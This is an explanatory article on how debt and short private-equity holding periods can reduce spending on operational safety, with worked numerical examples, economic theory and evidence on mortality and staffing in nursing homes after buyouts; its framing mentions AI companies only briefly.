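# How financial leverage and short ownership horizons affect spending on operational safety, from private equity buyouts to AI companies

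## What is a leveraged buyout, and what counts as safety spending?

A leveraged buyout is the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money, which the purchased company must then repay. The buyers are mostly private equity firms, which pool investors' money in funds of limited life, buy companies, change them and sell them. In the United States, these funds own companies that employ more than 12 million people, according to Bhardwaj, Gupta and Howell (2025), in *Capital Structure & Firm Outcomes*.

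Two features of these deals raise concerns about safety. A company with heavy debt has little room for a bad year, and an owner who plans to sell soon will be gone when the consequences of a cut arrive. Both may make it profitable to cut staff, maintenance and checks whose benefits come late or go to other people. Economists have looked for this effect in nursing homes, hospitals and several other industries, with mixed results. The same question now applies to AI developers, though their financing differs from a buyout in important ways. No study has isolated the effect of financing on an AI company's safety conduct, so any conclusion drawn about them from the buyout evidence is an inference.

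### A fund with an end date

MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2021) describes how private equity funds work. (MedPAC is a commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.) A private equity firm sets up a fund and asks pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich individuals to commit money to it. These outside investors supply about 95% of the total and play no part in choosing what the fund buys. The firm puts in the rest and manages the fund. It collects the committed money when it has found a company to buy, and investors cannot withdraw before the fund ends.

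The traditional fee is "2 and 20". Each year the firm collects 2% of the money that investors have committed. When it sells a company, it also takes 20% of the profit if the profit exceeds a threshold, typically 6% to 10%. Most of the firm's own earnings appear to come from this share of the profit, which depends on selling companies for more than they cost.

A fund usually lasts around ten years; Kaplan (2010) gives a range of 10 to 13. The firm buys companies in the first three to five years and has to sell them before the fund ends, so MedPAC puts the normal holding period at three to seven years.

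Lately owners have had to hold companies for periods at the long end of that range. Bain's *Global Private Equity Report* (2026) puts the average holding period for companies sold by buyout funds at about seven years, up from five to six years between 2010 and 2021. *Private Equity Holding Periods Keep Rising in Every Sector* (Private Equity Info, 2026) uses medians, which a few very long holds cannot distort, and gets 6.0 years for 2026 so far. Both figures leave out the many companies that have not yet found a buyer. Funds still hold a third of the US companies they bought in 2017, according to *2026 US Private Equity Outlook* (Choi, Walters and Waldock, 2026).

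A longer holding period need not mean a longer *ownership horizon*, which is how long an owner expects to keep the company. A manager who has expected to sell "next year" for four years has had a one-year horizon throughout. Deal lawyers interviewed for S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Private equity buyouts record longer holding periods in 2025* (2025) attributed delayed sales to high interest rates and to sellers waiting for better prices. One described owners who wait a few more months because another rate cut might be coming.

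When a private equity fund does sell a company, it may sell to a competitor or to another private equity fund. It can also list the company on a stock exchange, or have the company borrow enough to buy itself back. Bain describes listings as a minor route, though they attract attention. A newer option, the continuation vehicle, lets a manager move a company into a new fund that the same manager controls. Continuation vehicles account for less than 10% of exit value.

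### Who owes the debt

MedPAC reports that borrowed money can cover as much as 70% of the purchase price when credit is easy to get. The purchased company's assets serve as collateral, and the company makes the loan payments, not the private equity firm or its fund. If the company goes bankrupt, the fund usually loses only what it invested. Borrowing is also attractive because interest payments lower the company's taxable income.

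Seventy percent debt is far above current American practice. Buibish, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Q2 2026 US PE Breakdown* that debt has fallen over a decade from roughly half of the purchase price to about a third. In the median US buyout of 2025, the buyer paid 12.5 times the company's annual earnings, and the company's net debt was 4.7 times earnings.

In buyouts, "earnings" means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). This definition matters for safety because cutting wages, training, routine repairs or inspections raises EBITDA at once. Companies mostly record the cost of a new boiler or a replacement aircraft engine as depreciation, which EBITDA excludes. Postponing such a purchase therefore saves cash but doesn't raise the number on which buyers base their price.

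### One deal, worked through

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year. A fund buys it for $100 million, or ten times earnings, with $60 million of debt at 9% interest and $40 million of its own money. Interest is $5.4 million a year, which leaves $4.6 million of the earnings.

The fund then cuts annual staffing costs by 1, and nothing else changes. Earnings rise from 10 to 11, and the company sells for 110, still ten times earnings. The fund repays the 60 of debt and keeps 50, a 25% gain on the 40 it invested. An owner who had paid the whole 100 in cash would have gained 10% from the same cut.

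| | With 60 of debt | Without debt |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's money at purchase | 40 | 100 |
| Yearly earnings after interest, before the cut | 4.6 | 10 |
| Yearly earnings after interest, after the cut | 5.6 | 11 |
| Sale price | 110 | 110 |
| Left for the owner after repaying debt | 50 | 110 |
| Gain on the owner's money | 25% | 10% |

The example leaves out taxes, fees and the cash that builds up between purchase and sale, and it uses more debt than most deals today. At the 2025 medians, the same company would cost 125, with 47 borrowed and 78 from the fund. The cut would then add 12.5 to the sale price, a 16% return on the fund's money. The example's interest rate is also a little high. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US PE Breakdown* (2026) puts loans to typical buyout borrowers at 3.9 to 4.2 percentage points above the base rate in February and March, which comes to a total rate of between 7% and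 8%.

Both owners gain 10 from the cut, but debt makes that gain larger relative to the owner's stake. It magnifies losses in the same way. If earnings fall from 10 to 9, the indebted owner loses 25% of their stake. If earnings fall to 6, the company is worth exactly what it owes and the indebted owner loses the full 40, while the owner without debt still has 60.

At a multiple of ten, each unit of recurring annual cost cut before the sale adds ten to the price, because the buyer is paying for ten years' worth of the saving. A single skipped repair should add only the amount it saved. But if the repair is skipped in the year the buyer uses to set the price, and the buyer takes that year for a normal one, it also adds ten times the saving.

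A permanent saving of 1 a year is also worth about 10 to an owner who never sells, so the sale itself does not create the gain. But a permanent owner also bears the losses when thin staffing leads to an accident, a lawsuit or a departing customer. A seller passes those losses on to the buyer only if the buyer did not foresee them. A buyer who expects to rehire the missing staff will treat the company as earning 10 a year and pay 100, so the seller gains nothing from the cut at exit. A buyer who expects the cut to cost 0.4 a year in claims will pay 106.

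Private equity managers interviewed by MedPAC made much the same point in their own defense. They said they don't want to damage a company's long-term health because that would make it harder to sell at a profit, and they described themselves as more patient than stock-market investors, who watch quarterly results. Buyers do examine companies closely. In a survey of fund managers by Bain and the investment firm StepStone, one of the two most common obstacles to closing a deal in 2025 was an unwelcome discovery during the buyer's checks, such as poor-quality earnings or customers leaving. But commercial problems like these show up in sales records, while a reduced safety margin may go undetected until something goes wrong.

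The sale price is 110 whether the job that was cut was pointless or was the last check before an accident. If it was pointless, the owner has made the company better and deserves the gain of 10.

### Taking cash out before the sale

Owners can also take cash out before they sell the company. In a sale-leaseback, the company sells its buildings and rents them back. Suppose the company in the example, now earning 11, sells its premises for 20, passes the cash to the fund (its lenders would have to agree), and then pays 1.6 a year in rent. Its earnings drop to 9.4, so it would sell for 94 instead of 110. The fund would keep 34 of that after repaying the debt. With the 20 it already has, it ends up with 54 instead of 50. The company has 4.0 a year left after rent and interest instead of 5.6, and it owes the rent even in bad years. In nursing homes, lease payments rose by an average of 75% after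 buyouts and interest payments more than tripled, according to *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

The other common method is the dividend recapitalization, in which the company borrows more and pays the proceeds to its owners. If the example company borrows another 20 at 9%, the fund recovers half of its original 40 without selling anything, while the company's interest bill rises from 5.4 to 7.2 with no new investment in the business.

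Few buyouts involve a dividend recapitalization, but the sums are large. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 1,572 among 61,628 US buyouts, or 2.6%, and a typical one raised the company's total debt by 84%. They also found that the payouts made managers more likely to launch a new fund and lengthened the time they held the company. With buyers scarce, the practice has spread. Bloomberg's *Private Equity Borrows $94 Billion in 2025 to Fund Payouts* (2026) cites the ratings agency Moody's for the $94 billion, which covers only the US. Private Equity Wire's *PE-owned companies borrowed $94bn in 2025 to fund payouts* reports that about $50 billion of that went to the owners, up from $33 billion in 2024, and that much of the rest refinanced older debt.

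### What counts as safety spending

Operational safety investment is recurring or one-off spending that lowers the chance or severity of harm. It includes staffing, training, maintenance, testing, monitoring and compliance. This spending is very hard to identify in a company's accounts because companies rarely book safety as a separate cost. A night nurse gives out medicine, comforts people and notices when someone has stopped breathing properly, so it is unclear how much of the nurse's salary counts as safety spending. An airline mechanic's overtime may prevent a crash or only a delay. Lower total spending can result from neglect or from finding a cheaper way to do the same job.

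So researchers measure things that stand near safety, and these come in three kinds.

*Inputs* are the resources a company puts in, such as staff hours per patient or maintenance hours per aircraft. They respond quickly to a change of owner and are fairly easy to count, but a count that covers only some of the staff can mislead. In the nursing home study that the NBER summarized, hours for frontline caregivers fell by 3% relative to the industry, while hours for registered nurses rose by 8%. The researchers attributed the rise to regulators' closer attention to registered nurses.

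*Compliance* measures record what inspectors find, such as violations and fines. They are useful because an inspector applies one standard to many sites. But findings also depend on how often inspectors come and how well managers prepare for visits. A company can also satisfy every written rule while its margin of safety shrinks.

*Outcomes* are deaths, injuries and accidents. They are what people ultimately care about, but in many industries they are too rare to show whether spending cuts did harm. If a type of plant has one serious accident in every thousand years of operation, and cuts double that risk, a researcher who follows 100 such plants for five years should expect an average of half an accident without the cuts and one with them. After seeing none, or one, the researcher could conclude almost nothing about the cuts. Where deaths are common, as among frail patients, it is hard to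 know how many would have happened anyway.

### Why comparing owners misleads

Comparing companies that private equity owns with companies it does not is an imperfect test of ownership's effects, because owners are not assigned at random. Funds choose what to buy, and they may prefer struggling businesses or unusually promising ones. Customers choose too, so one hospital may have sicker patients than another. MedPAC found lower costs and lower patient satisfaction at private-equity-owned hospitals than at others, but warned that the differences were fairly small and that ownership might not be their cause. In *Congressional request*, a presentation by MedPAC's staff, Rollins, Linehan and colleagues (2021) similarly noted that some older nursing home research did not account for the selection of facilities or patients. They also had trouble identifying owners, because Medicare's records listed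 the private equity owner for some providers but not for others.

Studies comparing bankruptcy rates at buyout companies and other companies have produced conflicting results. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, cites a study of 484 buyouts of listed companies in its brief *Private Equity, Bankruptcy, and Layoffs* (2023). About 20% of those companies went bankrupt within ten years, compared with 2% of a control sample. The brief also lists a 2011 paper that found no higher bankruptcy rate among buyout companies, and a lower one where the owner was an experienced fund.

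Two statistical methods do better. *Difference-in-differences* compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a fund buys some factories, and over the next three years injuries there fall from 10 to 9 per thousand workers. Over the same period, injuries at similar factories that kept their old owners fall from 8 to 5, perhaps because of a new safety law. The first group improved by 1 and the second by 3, so the estimated effect of the buyout is 2 extra injuries per thousand workers. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups and of anything that affected both equally. It assumes that injury rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the buyout. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier years, which is reassuring but cannot rule out that the fund chose factories that were about to change anyway.

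An *instrumental variable* is an outside factor that pushes people toward one choice and has no other influence on the result. In health care, it is often distance to a facility. People tend to use a facility near home, so similar patients can end up at facilities with different kinds of owner because they live in different places. If patients who live closer to buyout-owned facilities fare worse, the researcher can attribute the gap to the facilities, as long as living there has no separate connection with health. No test can fully establish that condition, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible.

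The correction can be large. In the raw figures of Bhardwaj and colleagues, 9.2% of companies that had paid dividends from new debt went through bankruptcy or a debt restructuring within ten years, compared with 3.4% of similar companies that had not. That gap of about 6 percentage points understates the effect of the debt, because private equity firms tend to pick their healthiest companies for these payouts. The economists used as their instrument the volume of loan-buying funds that a private equity firm's regular banks were putting together, which made borrowing cheaper for that firm for reasons unrelated to any one of its companies. They estimated that the added debt raised the chance of distress by 22 percentage points. The estimate applies to companies whose owners borrowed because credit happened to be cheap, and a company that would have taken on the debt anyway might have coped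 better.

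## Why would debt or a short horizon reduce safety spending?

Suppose a company is worth 100 and faces a 5% chance of an accident that would destroy 80 of that value. A safety program would cut the chance to 2% and cost the owners 2. It would reduce the expected loss by 2.4 (3% of 80), so owners without debt would pay for it and gain 0.4 on average.

If the company has 60 of debt, the owners' stake is 40. After an accident the company is worth 20, all of which goes to the lenders, and the owners lose only their 40. The program is therefore worth just 3% of 40, or 1.2, to the owners, and they turn it down. The remaining 1.2 of benefit would go to the lenders, who would lose 40 of their 60 in an accident.

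This simplified model has one possible accident and no interest, taxes or fines. It assumes that everyone cares only about average gains and that lenders do nothing after lending. It also assumes that the owners pay the 2 with their own money, though they would also refuse to spend it if it came from the company's cash.

The example's numbers also favor the argument. Debt of 20 or less doesn't affect the decision, since the company could repay it even after an accident, and the owners start to refuse the safety program only when debt passes 33. In the median US buyout of 2025, net debt was about 38% of the price, just above that point. But if the program cost 1 instead of 2, the owners would still fund it even with debt of 60.

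### When lenders get the benefit

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, modeled the general case of this refusal, which economists call *debt overhang*. Suppose a company with no other assets can spend I on something that will be worth V. Without debt, its owners invest whenever V is greater than I. If the company owes lenders P, due after the decision, the lenders must be paid first, so the owners invest only when V is greater than I + P. They therefore turn down investments worth between I and I + P, even though these would increase the company's total value.

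Myers began with growth opportunities, such as the chance to buy a new asset, but argued that maintaining an existing one differs only in degree. A company has to keep spending on maintenance, recruitment and training to hold its value, and its owners can stop at any time. Myers wrote that "all variable costs are discretionary investments," which would include a night nurse's wages and a mechanic's overtime.

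The owners and lenders could in principle make a deal. If the lenders in the example contributed 0.9 toward the program's cost, the owners would pay 1.1 for a benefit of 1.2, and both sides would gain. Myers considered such renegotiation possible but expensive. Lenders would have to know what the project was worth, and they couldn't trust the managers' estimate, because managers working for the owners gain by understating it. With a safety program, the lenders would have to judge whether it really cuts the risk from 5% to 2%.

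Debt can also tempt owners to gamble. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the extreme case of an entrepreneur who has put $10,000 into a company that wants to borrow $100 million. The entrepreneur would favor investments with a small chance of a very large payoff, because the owner keeps most of the gains if they succeed and the lenders bear most of the losses if they fail.

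In the formal model of *risk-shifting*, an owner borrows on the promise of a safe project and then switches to a risky one. The owner's gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the company's total value, so the owner can profit even when the switch makes the company worth less.

Cancelling an existing safety program fits that equation. Suppose the example company already runs the program when it borrows the 60, and the owners then cancel it and keep the 2. They also take on 1.2 of extra expected loss, so they come out 0.8 ahead. The lenders are 1.2 worse off and the company as a whole is 0.4 worse off, and the difference is the owners' gain of 0.8. From outside, this looks more like a cost cut than a gamble.

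Lenders who expect the owners to scrap the program will charge for the added risk. In the example, they would ask for an extra 1.2 at the start. The owners then scrap the program anyway, because their interest rate is already locked in. They would do better if they could commit to keeping the program before they borrow, which is why owners accept *covenants*, loan conditions that restrict what the company may do. Myers compares such owners to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

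But lenders can't easily use covenants to control things like staffing or inspection. Jensen and Meckling argued that covenants would have to cover most of what the company does to protect lenders completely, and the lenders would end up more or less managing it. Myers thought no sane lawyer would draft a clause telling managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions". A limit on dividends is easier to write, and it helps because owners have less reason to cut spending if they can't take out the cash saved. It helps least in a crisis, when the company has no cash left and someone has to put in more.

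### More harm than the company can pay for

So far the accident has hurt only the owners and the lenders. Suppose instead that it leaves the company's property intact but does 500 of harm to patients or neighbors, for which the company is legally liable. The program now saves society 15. Owners without debt can lose at most the 100 that the company is worth, so the program saves them only 3. They would pay 2 for it but not 4, even though 4 is only about a quarter of what it saves society. Owners with 60 of debt still save only 1.2, so they would not pay either price.

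A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do is *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so the accident is no worse for them than one that causes $30,000 of harm. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, care rises with the injurer's assets, and someone with few enough assets takes no care.

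Injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause also take on activities they ought to avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The model has no lenders, but debt reduces the owners' stake much as a lack of assets does.

Negligence law can restore much of the incentive to spend on safety, provided that a court can tell afterwards whether the company was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. If a court would accept the program as proper care, running it eliminates the owners' whole expected liability instead of three-fifths of it. The program, which costs 2, is then worth 5 to owners without debt and 2 to owners with debt of 60.

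Insurance is a less certain remedy. The person with $30,000 has little reason to buy a $100,000 policy, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that other people now bear. Insured companies may also take less care if the insurer can't see what they do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe care, but can weaken them when insurers can't.

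Harm to outsiders also changes the lenders' incentives. When the accident destroyed the company's own property, the lenders stood to gain 1.2 from the program, so they had some reason to press for it. If the accident harms outsiders and the lenders' collateral ranks ahead of the victims' claims, the lenders recover their full 60, leaving 40 for victims who suffered harm of 500. Because these lenders lose nothing, they have no reason to ask about safety.

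### Quality that customers cannot see yet

*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) shows that debt can make it harder for a company to convince customers that it will deliver high quality. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) explains the reasoning in plainer terms, then tests it on airlines.

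Customers buy a ticket before they know how good the flight will be. If an airline cuts quality, it saves money at once and keeps charging the old price until people notice. Demand falls later, but if the airline has defaulted by then, its lenders bear most of the loss. Phillips and Sertsios describe the saving as an involuntary loan from consumers, which may be the only loan available to a company that no bank will lend to.

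If the owners in the example think the company has a 50% chance of failing for some other reason before any accident could happen, the program's benefit to them falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The company may also need the 2 that the program costs to make its next interest payment and survive until business improves.

This mechanism depends more on financial distress than on debt itself. A company with steady revenue may carry heavy debt for years without coming near default. Phillips and Sertsios argue that the incentive can also reverse once a company files for bankruptcy, with managers looking further ahead because the company can defer payments to creditors and has to persuade a judge that it has a future.

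Maksimovic and Titman found another exception, for companies whose assets would sell for a good price in liquidation. Without debt, an owner could ruin such a company's reputation by cheating customers, then close it and keep the money from selling its assets. Debt reduces the owner's gain because much of that money goes to the lenders.

A company can probably take an involuntary loan from its customers more easily by cutting safety than by cutting most other kinds of quality, because customers are less likely to notice. Airline passengers find out about a lost suitcase the same day, but they may never find out about a skipped inspection.

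### Selling before the harm arrives

An owner with no debt can also be reluctant to spend on safety if they plan to sell soon. In the earlier example of an accident that destroys 80, the program's benefits might arrive evenly over six years, but the owner sells after three. If the buyer can't tell whether the program exists, it doesn't affect the sale price. The owner then gets only half the benefit, 1.2, and refuses to pay 2 for the program. If the company also has 60 of debt, the owner's gain falls to 0.6.

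Buyers who suspect a company of skimping on safety will offer less for it, but *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why their suspicion doesn't solve the problem. In its model, managers can raise this year's earnings at the cost of a larger loss next year. Investors can't see them doing it, but they expect it and value every company lower as a result. A manager who resists gets the same discount and also reports lower earnings. So managers keep inflating earnings even though nobody is deceived, and their companies are worth less for it. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

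The model also gives the size of the distortion. For one more dollar of earnings today, managers will accept a loss next year of up to

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the share of their stock that managers will sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors put on current earnings when they predict future ones. If a manager has nothing to sell, π is zero and the expression equals 1 + r, which is the efficient answer. With illustrative inputs, not estimates, of a 10% required return, a manager who will sell a fifth of their stock, and an α of 0.3, the expression equals 2.2. This manager would give up $2.20 next year to report an extra $1 now. If investors took the extra dollar as permanent, α would be 1 and the share price would rise by α / r, or $10.

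Stein was writing about listed companies. A private equity fund is a more extreme case because it usually intends to sell everything, and the expression grows without limit as π approaches 1. But the buyer of a whole company can check it more closely than an ordinary stock-market investor.

In the model, managers first cut what Stein calls "invisible" investments, which look like ordinary running costs, such as extra staff time for looking after clients. They gain little by cancelling a new factory, because investors can see that investment in the accounts. Safety training and overlapping shifts also look like running costs. The pressure to cut is weaker at a start-up whose profits depend on an unfinished product, because investors can learn little about its future from current earnings.

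The program costs 2 in every case below.

| What the program is worth to | Accident destroys 80 of company value | Accident harms outsiders by 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner without debt who stays | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Owner without debt who sells halfway | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Owner with debt of 60 who stays | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Owner with debt of 60 who sells halfway | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Society | 2.4 | 15.0 |

### The case for debt

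Ten years after describing the costs of debt with Meckling, Michael Jensen made the best-known argument in its favor. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that managers with more cash than good uses for it tend to spend it on growth, because running a bigger company brings them more power and higher pay. A promise to pay interest binds managers much more than a promise to pay dividends, because they can cut dividends later, while lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay. Grossman and Hart (1982), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives*, had already studied how the threat of bankruptcy can lead managers to run a company better.

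Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil companies were rich in cash after the price rises of the 1970s and kept exploring after it stopped being profitable. Estimates of the value of what the industry found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. The companies also bought businesses they didn't understand, Mobil in retailing and Exxon in office equipment. Takeovers, and the debt that came with them, forced the companies to cut back.

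If a company wastes money like this, a buyout can cut costs substantially without reducing safety spending, and might even free money for safety.

Stein replied to Jensen that both their theories predict the cuts in costs and investment that companies make after buyouts. But Jensen's reading assumes that financial pressure removes only wasteful spending, which would require outsiders to be able to tell which spending is wasteful. If a company drops a worthwhile investment that its accounts treat as a running cost, its profit margin rises, and this looks like an efficiency gain.

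Jensen's argument about ownership applies more directly to the worked example. In buyouts of the time, senior managers often received 15% to 20% of the shares, while the investors controlled the board and watched the managers closely, which scattered shareholders rarely have the means to do. Closer supervision may help an owner spot dangerous neglect sooner, but it doesn't change how much the owner stands to lose.

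Some of those deals also used *strip financing*, in which each investor held roughly the same proportion of the shares as of the risky debt. An investor who owns a tenth of the example company's shares and a tenth of its debt gains 0.24 from the program and pays 0.2 for it, so they would support it. Strips therefore remove the conflict behind debt overhang and risk-shifting. They can't do this in a buyout whose loans end up with separate funds that buy loans. They also do little for outsiders, because even an investor who held all the shares and debt could lose no more than 100.

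Jensen also limited the claim, noting that the costs of debt rise as a company borrows more and that the discipline of debt matters less at fast-growing companies that have no spare cash and must keep going back to investors. Very few buyouts had ended in bankruptcy by 1986, but Jensen thought a thorough test would need time and another recession.

Defenders of short horizons argue that in a well-functioning market, even the briefest owner profits from a long-term investment, because the sale price rises as soon as buyers learn of it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* starts from this argument and examines what could make it fail. In the example, a buyer who could verify the safety program would pay 1.2 more for the company. The owner who sells halfway would then collect the full 2.4 and go ahead with the program.

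In the *Product Market Efficiency* model, short-term outside finance even protects quality. When a company secretly cuts quality, short-term investors capture most of the gain because their claims rise in value. The people who made the decision keep little of the gain and still suffer when the company's reputation falls, so they have less reason to cut quality. The model poorly describes a buyout fund that owns most of the shares and will sell them itself, because the fund would receive most of the gain.

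### Where to expect harm

Theory alone can't settle which of these forces is stronger, but it suggests that debt or an early sale should do the most damage when safety is hard to observe, the harm comes late and falls on outsiders, and customers cannot leave.

Almost every defense described above depends on someone being able to see the safety program, such as a buyer who would pay for it or an insurer who would lower the premium because of it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) makes this point about airlines. Passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to penalize a careless airline, but the airline may know more about its own safety than they do, in which case its finances can influence how much it spends on safety. Regulators can set a minimum, though finances may still affect how closely an airline complies.

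Whether a delay matters depends on how long the owner will keep the company. Suppose a cut causes trouble after three years. A fund that makes the cut in the first year of a six-year investment will still own the company when the trouble starts, but if it waits until the fifth year, it can keep the savings and sell before then. If short horizons drive cuts, the cuts should therefore cluster before a sale. Debt can discourage safety spending even without a delay. The indebted owners in the example would refuse the program even if the accident could happen tomorrow. But the debt must still be outstanding when the benefit arrives, since Myers's owners have the right incentives if their debt matures before they make the decision.

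Harm to outsiders produces the largest gap in the example, 15 against 1.2, and that gap is the hardest to close by negotiation. Lenders can protect themselves by charging a higher interest rate and buyers by paying a lower price, but a neighbor who would breathe the smoke from a fire has no contract with the company to renegotiate.

Customers do have a contract, and they can punish a careless company by going elsewhere. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that this threat works only if customers know which firm they are dealing with and are free to choose another. A frail nursing home resident may not know who owns the home, and may be unable to move to another or tell anyone that the care has become worse.

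## What happened in nursing homes after buyouts?

Nursing homes come close to the theory's worst case. Their frail patients can't easily leave. Government programs supply about 75% of the average American nursing home's revenue and pay a set daily rate that doesn't rise with the quality of care. Nursing staff account for about half of a home's operating costs, so cutting staff is an obvious way to save money.

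*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed evidence. It found that private equity ownership raised mortality among Medicare patients by 11%. The working paper, revised in August 2023, has the same estimate and explains the method. Gupta and colleagues matched a commercial list of private equity deals to Medicare's records and found 1,674 homes that private equity firms had bought in 128 deals between 2004 and 2015. They compared these only with other for-profit homes, because nonprofit homes may have aims besides profit.

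The study's patient records cover 4.2 million people who entered a nursing home between 2005 and 2016. Each person counts once, for their first stay, so that a death can be assigned to a single home. About 18% died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

### How the study worked

Gupta and colleagues used difference-in-differences for the simpler of their two estimates, allowing each region to follow its own trend. After adjusting for age, sex, 17 diseases and a few other traits, they found that mortality rose by 0.3 percentage points at acquired homes relative to other homes, or about 2% of the average mortality rate.

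But the patients also changed after buyouts. The share of new patients with dementia fell by 1.6 percentage points from an average of 17%, and new patients needed slightly less help with daily tasks. Medicare's payment rules probably explain much of this. Medicare pays more for patients who need more care, but the increase covers only a fraction of the added cost. In those years it also paid extra for physical therapy, which healthier patients tolerate better. The homes may have selected these patients, or new advertising and hospital contacts may have changed who came. Either way, healthier patients would make a buyout look safer than it was.

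Gupta and colleagues therefore used distance as an instrumental variable. For each patient, they took the distance to the nearest private equity home and subtracted the distance to the nearest other home. Half of all patients lived within 4.8 miles of the home they used, and a third used the nearest one, so this difference strongly affects where people go. The difference also changes for everyone nearby when a fund buys a home.

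Patients who lived relatively close to a nursing home owned by private equity were similar to those who lived farther away. The average age was 81 in both groups, and 21% of the closer group had diabetes, compared with 22% of the farther group. But 24% of the closer group went to a private equity home, compared with 4% of the farther group.

By this method, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by 2.0 percentage points, which is 11% of the average risk. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.3 points.

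If hidden differences in health explain the whole gap between 0.3 and 2.0, the people who entered homes after buyouts must have been about 1.7 percentage points less likely to die than their age and medical records suggest. That would be a big shift, given how modest the visible changes in patients were. The people who go to whichever home is closest may also be unusually vulnerable, so the larger estimate may describe them better than other patients. Gupta and colleagues allow for both explanations.

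### Which patients the estimate covers

The estimate covers only patients who were over 65, had been in hospital within the previous month and stayed in the home for less than 100 days, so it leaves out people who live in a home for years. Medicare patients account for about 60% of the people who enter nursing homes but only 15% of the days patients spend there.

Strictly, the main result applies only to patients who entered a private equity home because it was closer. Gupta and colleagues used a further model to extend it to the average patient in their sample and estimated 2.3 points. In that model, the people most inclined to enter a private equity home fared worst, while the most reluctant may have done slightly better there than elsewhere. This extension is less secure than the main result because it needs extra assumptions. An early draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare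 Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), reported only 1.3 points from the same exercise, with a standard error of 1.4, which is compatible with no effect.

Gupta and colleagues also concluded that lower-risk patients account for most of the harm, but this depends on whether harm is measured in relative or absolute terms. Mortality rose by about 2 percentage points among both low-risk and high-risk patients. Because 14% of low-risk patients and 29% of high-risk patients die within the period, that is a relative increase of 14% for low-risk patients and 7% or 8% for high-risk ones. The high-risk estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

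The researchers estimated roughly 22,500 additional deaths by applying this rate to about 1.18 million patients at private equity homes over twelve years. The figure in the 2021 draft was 20,150. Both figures are rough. The confidence interval alone runs from about 7,000 to 39,000 deaths, and 1.18 million is about twice the number of private equity patients in the sample used to estimate the rate.

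### From nurse hours to rent

The staffing shift reported in the NBER summary amounted to a few minutes per patient per day. After a buyout, each patient got about five minutes less from frontline staff (nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses), out of roughly three hours, and two to three minutes more from registered nurses, who have the most training. Frontline hours fell right after the deal, while registered nurses' hours began to rise only in the third year. Total nursing time fell by 1.2%, and spending on nurses fell by 2% to 2.5%.

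Losing five minutes of frontline care per patient per day seems too small a change to explain the rise in deaths. Gupta and colleagues checked this with an estimate from California, where an extra hour of daily care per patient had cut deaths by 15%. On that basis, losing five minutes would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, or an eighth of the effect they found. Staffing may also have changed in ways that total hours don't measure, such as heavier use of part-time workers, which the researchers couldn't observe.

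Private equity homes also kept some patients longer. The chance that a stay would last more than 15 days rose by 4 percentage points, while the chance of staying beyond 35 days changed little. Medicare pays the full cost for only the first 20 days, so this pattern brings in the most money. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the longer stays may have raised mortality, since the extra deaths occurred mainly among patients with shorter-than-average stays. But comparing patients by length of stay is hard when the owner influences that length.

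In their 2021 draft, Gupta and colleagues also reported that patients at private equity homes were 50% more likely to start taking antipsychotic drugs, which doctors are supposed to avoid giving to older people because the drugs are associated with higher mortality. They attributed about 15% of the extra deaths to these drugs. The 2023 revision has no estimate for antipsychotics, which leaves more of the mortality effect unexplained.

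Nursing homes did slightly worse on inspections after buyouts. Medicare rates homes from one star to five on compliance with care standards, such as labeling drugs properly and disinfecting surfaces. The average rating fell by 0.08 stars and stayed lower for at least five years. The whole decline came from homes that got an above-median share of revenue from Medicare.

The results on patients' well-being fit a decline in care, but they add little independent support to the finding on deaths. In the simpler comparison, loss of mobility became 6.2% more common, pressure ulcers 8.5% and worsening pain 10.5%. With the distance instrument, loss of mobility became 3% more common and worsening pain 8.3%, but neither increase was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and pressure ulcers did not increase.

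After buyouts, the homes paid more to their owners, landlords and lenders. Gupta and colleagues found that rent and interest rose steeply and management fees rose by 5.7%. These percentages are shaky because most homes seem to have reported none of these costs, but the dollar averages are consistent with the increases. Private equity homes reported an average of about $141,000 a year in interest, compared with $6,000 at other homes. Reported net income didn't change. They infer that the new owners shifted spending away from staff and toward items that help the fund make a profit.

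Staffing and ratings fell more at homes that had large liabilities per bed before the buyout, and at homes whose buyers specialized in health care. The fund's age, a rough guide to how soon it would have to sell the home, made no statistically clear difference.

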